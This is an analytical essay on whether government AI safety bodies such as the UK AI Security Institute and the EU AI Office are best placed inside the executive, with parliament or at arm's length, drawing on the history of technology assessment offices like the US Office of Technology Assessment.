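# Where Government AI Safety Bodies Should Sit, and What the History of Technology Assessment Suggests

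## Technology assessment, AI safety bodies and the three placements

Governments have begun to set up public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and advise on its risks, and each government has to decide where in the state to put one. It can keep the body inside the executive, as a unit of a ministry or the prime minister's office. It can give the body to parliament, whose members scrutinise ministers. Or it can put the body at arm's length from both, with public funding and its own board but no minister or legislator directing its daily work.

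A government can also change where its AI safety body sits. In July 2026 the UK moved responsibility for its AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and split up the ministry that had housed the institute, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

Since the 1970s, states have faced the same decision about where to place an older kind of expert body, the technology assessment office. Some of these offices lasted for decades, while others lost their funding or became private foundations. Their history offers evidence about placement that AI safety bodies cannot yet provide, because most are only a few years old.

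### What technology assessment is

Technology assessment (TA) is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions. Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas explain it with the example of a bridge in their introduction to a 2004 volume from the Europäische Akademie, a German institute that studies the consequences of science. An engineer works out how to build the bridge, while an assessor asks whether anyone needs one at that spot or whether a ferry would do, and compares how each option would affect health, the economy and the environment.

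In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (1972), Walter Hahn and Rosemary Chalk, who worked for the US Congress's research service, gave an early definition of technology assessment. They wrote that an assessment covers all the significant consequences of an innovation, good and bad, including indirect and delayed ones, but does not decide whether anyone should use the technology. Decker and Ladikas later proposed a broader definition, reproduced in *Technology Assessment of Information and Communication Technologies* (2018), which describes assessment as a scientific, interactive and communicative process that contributes to "the formation of public and political opinion".

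In classical technology assessment, analysts describe what could be done and politicians decide what should be done. Decker and Ladikas doubt that anyone can keep those two jobs apart. Choosing which effects matter enough to study already involves values. This is relevant to placement because whoever directs the analysts may also influence that choice.

### Why legislators wanted it

The term "technology assessment" originated in the US House of Representatives. Hennen and Nierling, in *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*, date it to 1967, when Congressman Emilio Daddario introduced a bill on the subject. Hahn and Chalk found it slightly earlier, in a report that a House science subcommittee published on 17 October 1966. The subcommittee was worried about pesticides, pollution, radioactive waste, unemployment and computer data banks, and wanted an "early warning" system for the good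 and bad results of technology.

Worry about technology's side effects explains the name of the Office of Technology Assessment better than it explains why Congress created it. The historian Gregory Kunkle argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995) that Congress mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive. He quotes George Miller, chairman of the House science committee, complaining in the early 1960s that members had to take a great deal on faith. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied for expert advice on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In 1972 Representative Charles Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

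Some of this was salesmanship. Critics in industry had begun to call the idea "technology arrestment", and the economist Larry Ruff had told the subcommittee that nobody could trace a technology's effects even in hindsight. Daddario and the bill's other supporters responded by talking less about managing technology and more about information for Congress. But Miller and Bartlett had complained years before the backlash, and before anyone had coined the term, which supports Kunkle's reading.

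The executive branch also had plans for technology assessment. President Nixon set up a National Goals Research Staff in 1969 to study the long-range effects of social trends, and in 1970 the National Academy of Public Administration delivered a report, *A Technology Assessment System for the Executive Branch*. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes both. Congress still created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, which answered only to the legislature.

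### How it spread to Europe

European legislators felt a similar need from the 1970s onwards, and a series of TA institutes with ties to national parliaments followed in the 1980s and 1990s. Hennen and Nierling describe OTA as the role model, but many of the European institutes set out to stimulate public debate as well as inform parliament, and involved citizens and interest groups in their work. *Assessing Technological Innovations* (Heyen et al., 2022) describes this as a second phase of TA, which moved from expert advice towards giving the people affected by a project a say. Decker and Ladikas report doubts about whether a handful of participants can speak for everyone else, and whether public participation weakens the science.

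In 1990 the European bodies formed a network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA). It covers parliamentary TA, meaning technology assessment for a parliament, whoever employs the staff. EPTA's *Organisational rules* set the conditions for full membership. A unit must:

- operate in Europe
- devote itself to TA or related work
- serve a parliament
- have its own budget and secretariat
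- have competence in scientific and technological issues
- apply in writing

EPTA now has 12 full members and 11 associates, compared with 14 and 4 on its 2016 list. The associates include bodies in the United States, Japan, Chile and South Korea. An associate may fall short of the requirements for full membership on location, on having its own budget and secretariat, or on technical competence, but it must serve a parliament.

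EPTA therefore sorts bodies by whom they work for. Its council sets no condition on who appoints a director or where the budget comes from. Some members are permanent committees of legislators, some are units in a parliament's administration, and others are independent institutes with a mandate to advise parliament. The independent institutes raise most of the difficulties about placement.

### What an AI safety body does

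An AI safety body is a public body that tests advanced AI models or advises government on their risks, whether or not its name includes the word "safety". The UK body is called the AI Security Institute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose mission statement commits its members to work together on research, testing and guidance, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

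Testing sets these bodies apart. The AI Security Institute examines leading models before and after their release. It studies, for example, how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it behaves as its makers intended. Testing before release gives the company time to fix faults, while later tests can cover the version the public uses and methods of attack unknown at launch.

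AI safety bodies use the results to give advice. In September 2026 the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons that, according to the institute, the length of cyber task that the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The bodies also do research, much of it on how to test models well and keep them under control. Members of the network publish guidance for other testers on topics such as choosing a benchmark and drawing out a model's full abilities.

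Few of these bodies can compel anyone to act. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies have no legal duty to share their models with it. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can act through the office to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines.

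Technology assessment offices could neither impose fines nor run tests. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 expressly barred the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. Its analysts relied on documents, outside experts and contractors, whereas an AI safety body needs access to the models it assesses.

### Four questions that define a placement

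Where a body sits depends on who hosts it, who appoints and removes its head, who funds it, and who receives its findings first. The terms "independent" and "governmental" are too vague to capture this. In a pure case, all four criteria indicate the same placement.

| | Executive-embedded | With parliament | Arm's-length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A ministry, an agency under ministerial direction, or the office of a president or prime minister | A parliamentary committee or parliament's own administration | A separate institution, or a host such as an academy |
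| Head | Ministers or their officials appoint and remove | Legislators or parliamentary officials appoint and remove | The body's board or host appoints and removes |
| Money | The executive's budget | Parliament's budget | A public grant, which a ministry or parliament may control |
| First reader | Ministers and officials | Committees or members | Whoever the mandate names, sometimes the public |

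The question about the head covers who appoints them, how long the term runs, the grounds for removal, and what other posts they may hold. Congress forbade OTA's director and deputy director to take any other job. The UK allows more overlap. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also announced a second role for Leung as security adviser to the government's own AI Taskforce.

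A minister who sees a finding a week before parliament does has time to prepare an answer or try to delay publication. When the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, his office published the letter the next day. The delay was very short, but what matters for placement is that the prime minister's office was the one to publish.

Real bodies often don't fit neatly into one placement. For decades the Danish Board of Technology advised parliament, its main reader, and so looked parliamentary. But its money came from the research ministry, which made it dependent on the executive. Hennen and Nierling describe how the ministry eventually cut its budget to zero, arguing that the money should go to strategic research.

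OTA nearly had a similar split. The bill that reached the House floor in 1972 placed the office in the legislative branch but gave it an eleven-member board, with only four of them members of Congress. Representative Jack Brooks objected that the president would choose the four public members and the Comptroller General, and that a presidential appointee would choose the head of Congress's research service. Those six could outvote the four legislators and pick the office's director, who held the eleventh seat. The House agreed with Brooks by 29 votes to 19. The final Act gave all the votes to twelve legislators, six from each party.

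When the answers point to different placements, the best way to classify a body is by who directs its daily work. If a minister can tell its head what to work on next week, the body is executive-embedded, even if it often briefs parliament. If neither ministers nor legislators can do so, it is at arm's length. By that standard the Danish board was at arm's length, though its funding was a weak point.

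### Four tests of a placement

**Independence** is always from a particular person or institution. Congress made OTA independent of the president but, Kunkle notes, kept rather tight control of the office itself. Formal independence depends on how far the rules stop a sponsor from dismissing the body's head, choosing its topics, holding back its reports or cutting its money, and anyone can check this in the founding law or charter. OTA's director, for instance, had a six-year term, but the board could end it sooner, and the Act listed no grounds the board had to show. Actual independence depends on what the sponsor does in practice, and checking it requires looking at how the sponsor responded when the body's findings embarrassed it. If that has never happened, the body's actual independence is untested.

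**Influence** is a traceable effect of a body's findings on what decision-makers know, debate or do. The Europäische Akademie volume similarly sorts the effects of TA into raising knowledge, forming opinions and prompting action. A claim of influence should name the finding, the person who received it and what changed. Narayan's statement meets this test at the lowest level, knowledge, because a minister gave the institute's result to the Commons. It does not show that the result changed any policy. Showing that would also require some reason to think that ministers were not going to act anyway.

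**Survival** means that a body continues to exist with its function intact. Comparing its tasks, resources and users before and after a change of government or host shows whether it has survived. Legal existence is not enough. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the Act that created it, so the office still exists in statute without any staff. A body that gets a new name or moves to a new ministry may still have survived.

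**Capture** is a body's persistent tendency to favour the interests of those it examines or those who sponsor it. Unlike a loss of independence, it does not require anyone to give an order. Bartlett's 1963 complaint describes how it happens. When the only people who understand a programme are those who profit from it, their view becomes the expert view. One mild report is weak evidence of capture, and a staff with many former industry employees shows only that the body is exposed to it. Better evidence would come from comparing several years of a body's findings with those of outsiders who studied the same subjects. If its errors and omissions consistently favour the same party, capture is the likely explanation.

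A placement that does well on one test can do badly on another. Distance protects a body from its sponsor's wishes, but it also removes the sponsor's reasons to listen to the body and fund it. The former director of the Flemish parliament's now-closed TA institute told an interviewer that "independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble". Hennen and Nierling also report an argument by Delvenne and colleagues, scholars of TA in Belgium, that a TA body that tries to serve every party in parliament "loses its teeth". Broad support helps such a body last but somewhat limits what it can achieve.

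Voluntary access gives an AI safety body direct influence but exposes it to capture. A body that sees a model early can persuade the company to fix a fault before release. But the company can refuse access next time, and the testers know this when they write up their findings. A legal right of access would remove that threat. The Commons committee lists the lack of one among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

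## The case for placing the body inside the executive

Most governments that have an AI safety body keep it inside the executive. UK ministers and officials have explained their reasons in some detail, starting with who has to respond to a test result. Suppose testers discover that a new model can help an amateur break into hospital networks. Someone has to call the company, warn the hospitals and tell allied governments. Ministers and their officials can do all of that the same day, whereas a parliamentary committee would have to arrange a hearing and then ask ministers to act.

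### What its supporters argue

The UK's AI Security Institute uses its closeness to ministers to recruit. In a July 2026 job advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the institute told applicants that it had "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. On its *Careers* page, it argues that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government". Until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In November the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister.

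Supporters' favourite precedent is the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured the UK's Covid-19 vaccines. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government modelled its AI taskforce on it in 2023, promising "the same agility and delegated authority". Andy Burnham's government used the same precedent for a different AI taskforce in 2026. The Vaccine Taskforce is a good example of speed, but ministers badly wanted vaccines and shared in its success. A testing body sometimes has to tell ministers that a product they are promoting is dangerous, and the precedent offers no evidence on how well a unit close to the prime minister does that.

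The second argument is about access to secrets. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the institute's first home, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argues that only governments can run national security evaluations because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a model would really help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard and whether the model's answers are right, and governments classify some of that knowledge.

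The institute has drawn advisers and leaders from the government's national security staff. The early advisory board described in Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser responsible for intelligence and defence. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in mid-2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The institute's security engineers need government clearance, and to get it they should normally have lived in the UK for five years.

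Secrecy is a strong reason to have cleared staff and secure premises, but a weaker reason to put a minister in charge. Private contractors run the main US nuclear weapons laboratories for the Department of Energy, and their staff handle some of the most closely guarded secrets. An arm's-length tester could work under similar rules. It would need an agreement with the intelligence agencies, though, and a Cabinet Office unit may get one more easily.

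Supporters also say that companies deal more readily with people who hold power. A government can regulate an AI company, buy its products and approve its data centres, so the company has reasons to stay on good terms with it. By June 2023, before the UK's taskforce had published anything, leading developers had promised it early or priority access to their models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the institute's close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" and that its tests had found many vulnerabilities in models.

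But companies had already given access to an outside tester with no power over them. The taskforce's progress report mentions that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their systems before release. State power may win a tester more access, or keep it for longer, but the UK government has not used its power to make access compulsory, so the institute still depends on the companies' consent.

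The fourth argument is money, and the UK record here is impressive. The government committed £100 million in April 2023, without passing a law and two months before it named a chair. It also got around its own pay scales. A post advertised in July 2026 sat outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data specialists, and most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000. Almost half of the highest salary was a "technical allowance" of £70,395, added to a base of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applied only to the base.

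These arrangements show how quickly an executive can make exceptions for a project it cares about, but also that its usual rules make those exceptions necessary. A separate body with its own pay rules might not need a special allowance, which a later government could end more easily than it could rewrite a statute.

### From taskforce to institute

The taskforce that became the institute began with almost no frontier AI expertise. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced in June 2023 that Hogarth, an investor and entrepreneur, would chair it. When he arrived, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, by Hogarth's count, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. Hogarth (2023) reported that by the end of October the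 research team had tripled in capacity and had 150 years of combined experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce said recruitment was still the hardest part of the work.

In law and accounting, the taskforce was an ordinary part of DSIT, though Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". The department's most senior civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Unusually, Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running the prime minister's domestic private office.

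On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described this as putting the taskforce on "a permanent footing". The research team and its chair moved to the institute. The taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's AI industry, stayed with DSIT's policy staff. The institute therefore had a narrower mission than the taskforce, but it still answered to the same ministers as the people promoting AI.

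The institute was to test models, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. DSIT said it would not declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release one. The institute was "permanent" in the sense that DSIT promised to keep funding it every year until the end of the decade at the taskforce's 2024–25 level, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

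### The independence that ministers promised

In 2024 a new Labour government told the UK Parliament that a bill on the most powerful AI models would put the institute on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that the bill would also turn the institute, then a directorate of DSIT, into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Slashdot carried the newspaper's account in *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Kyle repeated the plan to MPs in December, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*.

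This is awkward for supporters of executive placement, because the minister in charge of the institute was saying that it needed more independence than a directorate could have. His government never explained publicly why it had changed its mind. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute.

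By then Kyle had shown how much control a minister has over a directorate. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, he renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He said its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department would deal with.

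DSIT's founding paper does not fit that account very well. In 2023 the department listed "societal impacts" among four likely priorities for early testing, and gave biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy as examples. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the renaming broadened the mandate. It did add work, including a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office, but the remit also narrowed, because Kyle publicly excluded a subject that had been on the original list.

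He made these changes without a vote in Parliament. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any country, open or closed. Many people would agree with that instruction, but the same power lets a minister tell testers to examine fewer models. That power makes the institute an executive-embedded body, even if its staff consider themselves independent.

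By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. The institute, which was not created by statute, also had over £15 million for grants to outside researchers and priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost at once, less than three and a half years after Sunak created it. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and most digital policy to the culture department. The AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, within a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

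The UK government gave two main reasons for the wider change. It argued that technology and innovation are not separate sectors of the economy, so the work should sit in the departments where it can have "the most direct impact". AI, however, needed a push from the centre. *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced an AI Taskforce to "transform public services and unlock growth". Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, would lead it and report to the prime minister. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, would attend Cabinet.

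Neither announcement gave a reason specific to the institute. The government's fact sheet lists its transfer alongside AI strategy and the use of AI in the civil service, as part of a "step change" in adopting the technology. The same reorganisation moved AI testing closer to ministers but created an agency to run services such as recruitment and pensions at arm's length.

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a UK think tank, thought the whole reorganisation "a mistake". Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* argued that DSIT had been a rare well-planned new department. It could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's own digital services, and it had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation. Restructuring departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. Dunlop also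 doubted that the centre of government would be any better at spreading AI through the public sector, since the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it sat in the Cabinet Office.

Industry was divided. The trade body techUK published an open letter against abolishing DSIT before Burnham took office (The Stack, *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise*, 2026). Some companies welcomed the AI minister's seat at the Cabinet table (ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*).

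Some of the disruption Dunlop expected followed. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that ministers still had not assigned a "small number of policy areas" to a department, and that some staff did not know where they would work. AI growth and infrastructure had gone to the business department and cyber security to the culture department, while Narayan worked across two departments. The institute studies how AI can help with cyber attacks, so it now has to work with a department other than its own on the policy response.

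Parliament also had trouble reaching the institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne 2026). The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but a body with direct access to the prime minister also has less reason to respond quickly to anyone else.

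Dunlop's criticism applies more to AI policy in general than to the institute. The Government Digital Service needed other departments to change how they worked, whereas the institute mainly needs computers, specialists and access to models. Its resources have grown since the move. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October, over an unspecified period. The larger concern is that the institute now shares an office with a taskforce set up to promote AI. DSIT was also responsible for both safety and promotion, but the prime minister has a more personal stake in the new taskforce's success.

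### The EU AI Office

In October 2026 the AI minister compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until the state created an inspectorate of four people in 1833. The comparison supports building expert institutions, but those inspectors could enforce a law and enter a mill without the owner's permission, and the AI Security Institute has no equivalent powers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called for a dedicated regulator with such powers.

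The European Union's AI Office is closer to Narayan's example. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it in the directorate-general that handles digital policy. In its 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Parliament had instead proposed an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Under the final Act, the office is a function of the Commission, and any power the Act gives the office legally belongs to the Commission.

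Those powers build up in stages. The Commission can first require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. If this does not show whether the maker is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the maker to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

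Supporters of executive placement can fairly say that a parliament's advisers could not order a company to withdraw a product, because that is an executive act and somebody has to answer for it. But politicians need not direct the people who do it. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent of their governments, and they regularly fine technology companies. Like the UK institute, the AI Office also has mixed loyalties, because the Commission uses it to promote European AI as well as to police it. The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will act against a company that Europe wants to attract.

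### Other executive AI safety bodies

The OECD describes the UK institute as the model for later bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The US centre sits in the Commerce Department. The table shows where six other governments placed theirs and the initial funding they announced.

| Country and start | Host | Money | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Part of the agency's budget | Government decision |
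| Canada, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | C$50 million over five years | Government decision |
| South Korea, November 2024 | A state-funded research institute under the science ministry | Part of the host's public funding | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| India, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the IT ministry | Part of the mission's budget | Government decision |
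| France, January 2025 | Joint direction by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | Budgets of the member bodies | Government decision, with no new legal entity |
| Australia, announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | Government decision |

These bodies differ in how close they are to ministers. Australia's is a unit of a ministry. Japan and South Korea put an existing institution between the minister and the testers, and France's institute mainly coordinates existing organisations. India's relies on a network of universities and other partners for much of its research.

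The table also weakens the argument about money. Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the UK institute receives. Executive placement let the UK spend heavily because two prime ministers wanted to. Where leaders care less, a ministry can keep its AI safety body small, and the body has no budget of its own.

### Technology assessment inside the executive

Executive branches have also tried technology assessment, and their record goes back further than that of the AI safety bodies. In one early attempt, President Nixon set up the National Goals Research Staff in 1969, and the White House disbanded it after it published a single report in the summer of 1970.

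The European Commission's attempt lasted longer. In 1978 the member states approved Forecasting and Assessment in Science and Technology (FAST) as an experimental programme of a few years. Riccardo Petrella led a small team in the Commission's research directorate that studied how technology might change Europe and what the Community should therefore research. The programme's first round covered work and employment, the information society, and the effects of advances in biology, which it called the "bio-society".

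FAST worked close to the officials who read its advice, which is the advantage that supporters of executive placement promise. Its ideas on biotechnology fed into the Community's research programmes, and Mark Cantley, who had worked on the bio-society theme, went on to run the Commission's coordination unit for biotechnology. But the Commission had asked the team to help it choose what to fund, so the team's advice was most useful when it identified something new to support. A warning to drop one of the Commission's favourite projects would have had less influence.

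The member states renewed FAST in the 1980s and later folded it into a wider programme called MONITOR. It ended in the first half of the 1990s. Much of the Commission's work on the future of technology then passed to an institute in Seville within its in-house research service, and a reorganisation in 2016 retired that institute's name as well. The Commission still wanted advice about technology throughout, but it kept changing who gave the advice and what they studied, and a team whose mandate ran for a few years at a time could do little about it.

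South Korea instead wrote the duty into law. Its Framework Act on Science and Technology of 2001 requires the government to assess in advance how new technologies will affect the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment, and to use the results in policy. The science ministry is responsible, and KISTEP, a public institute that evaluates and plans research, carries out the assessments. The first, in 2003, covered the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and the 2015 round covered gene editing and artificial intelligence. Experts write most of the analysis, and members of the public have taken part in later rounds through a citizens' forum.

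The ministry sends the results to other ministries, which have to take them into account in their research plans or find ways to limit the harm. Formally, this is a stronger link to decisions than most parliamentary offices have. But the ministry that funds and promotes new technology also oversees the choice of technologies to assess, so it can pick subjects that cause it little trouble. The other ministries can also easily meet their duty to take the results into account without changing much.

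Still, the Korean assessments have continued under presidents from both main parties, while Nixon's staff and FAST are gone. The difference that stands out is that Korean law requires the assessments. A government that wanted to stop them would have to ask the legislature to repeal the duty, whereas the White House and the Commission only had to let a project end. Three cases cannot prove that the law kept the assessments going, and the US Office of Technology Assessment closed when Congress withdrew its money, even though it was established by law. But the UK institute has more in common with the two that ended. It works close to power and its budget is growing, and a prime minister could move it again, or close it, without asking Parliament to change the law.

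## The case for placing the body with parliament

When ministers control the testing of AI models, they also control much of what legislators learn from it. A parliament writing a law on advanced AI, or checking whether ministers acted on a worrying test result, then has to get its evidence from the ministers it oversees. Supporters of parliamentary placement want legislators to have their own experts. They also argue that a body with clients in every party must be fair to all of them or lose some. Their main example is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which worked for Congress from 1974 to 1995.

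### Why legislators want their own advisers

Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, describes research showing that congressional committees are less likely to invite executive officials when the president belongs to the other party. A committee that distrusts the government's experts therefore needs other experts to call on. The same research found that committees that had relied on OTA could not attract research experts of the same level after OTA closed. The loss of OTA's contacts may explain this, though Congress also cut its committee staff in 1995, which would have made good witnesses harder to find.

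A legislature most needs its own advice when it is separate from the government. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003) argue in *Shaping the impact* that OTA suited a country where the president and Congress often disagree and committees hold much of the legislative power. In the UK or Germany, the government usually has a parliamentary majority, whose members have less reason to fund advice that might embarrass their own ministers. The opposition and cross-party committees still need that advice. A parliamentary AI safety body there would need rules that let the minority choose some of the body's work. Otherwise, the government could steer it through its own MPs.

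### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972. The board of the Office of Technology Assessment first met on 10 April 1973, and the office began work the following January, according to its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

The board had six senators and six representatives, with three members from each party in each chamber, so neither party could outvote the other, whatever the election results. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and executive agencies had to give OTA the information it requested. OTA also had an advisory council of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies. Emilio Daddario, OTA's first director, told Congress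 in 1977 that legislators had created the council in a hurry and never properly defined its role.

Studies at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with informal conversations between its staff and a congressional committee, according to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The committee's chair then made a formal request, personally or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also request a study, as could its director after consulting the board, but ordinary members of Congress could not. In practice, most requests came from a chair and the senior minority member together, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*.

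OTA received far more requests than it could accept. Its staff considered whether they had the resources, whether they could contribute anything useful and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then put a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

For each major study, OTA assembled a panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA deliberately chose members with different views and did not ask them to agree. Its staff remained responsible for the conclusions, and they also visited sites, ran workshops and hired contractors for particular analyses. OTA's figures for outside participants vary widely, from as many as 1,500 in some years in the annual report to nearly 5,000 a year in *The Assessment Process*.

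Staff and outside experts reviewed each OTA draft, the director approved it, and the board decided whether to release it. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had joined the board in 1987, told the Senate that the board ensured each project had followed the required procedures (quoted in Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). A board member could therefore vote to release a report without agreeing with it. OTA sent the report to the committee that had requested it and a summary to every member of Congress, and then published it. The Act let the board withhold material for reasons such as national security.

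OTA's reports set out policy options and what each would involve, but did not recommend one. A full assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages, according to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*. Such a delay would be a serious problem for a body studying advanced AI. If the length of cyber task that the best models can complete kept doubling every five months, as the UK institute estimates, it would grow about twelvefold during one such study. OTA partly made up for the delay with briefings, testimony and shorter papers.

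OTA was small. It had 42 staff in its first year, and from 1985 Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, though contractors brought the total to about 200 in the early 1990s. Of the research staff, 58% had doctorates. About 40% were hired temporarily for particular studies, which let OTA change its expertise as its subjects changed. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. In 2019 prices, it peaked at about $35 million in 1992. OTA usually had 30 to 60 projects under way and produced nearly 750 publications over its lifetime, counting background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

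*Policy analysis at OTA* (1993) is an internal review that the Office of Technology Assessment circulated to its staff. Five staff members examined 18 reports and interviewed congressional staff from both parties. The interviewees thought the work was generally objective, "with some lapses", but often slow and hard to read. Eight of the 18 reports had no index. OTA's managers had chosen the sample, so the praise deserves some caution, but the reviewers had little reason to invent the criticisms.

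### Did having many masters keep the office neutral?

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA was neutral because it served many clients who wanted different things. An adviser who works for a president has one client with known aims, and can prosper by helping to achieve them. OTA had to satisfy two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees. A report that took sides would please some of these clients and anger others who voted on OTA's budget, so its best strategy was to avoid taking sides. On this account, another legislature could hope to get the same result by having its experts serve a similarly divided set of clients.

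OTA's early history supports this. Russell Peterson, who became its second director in 1978, drew up his own list of subjects to study. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, notes that board members resented this bid for autonomy and that Peterson lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests and kept OTA away from controversy. He stayed until January 1993, a period in which the Republicans won and then lost control of the Senate. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) reports that by 1991 a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution had found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

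But the board was evenly split from the start, and critics still accused the early OTA of working for Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who chaired the board for part of the 1970s. The even split did give later directors a strong reason to avoid such suspicions. OTA's working methods may also deserve some of the credit, because a panel of people who disagree is likely to notice a biased draft, whoever the analysts work for.

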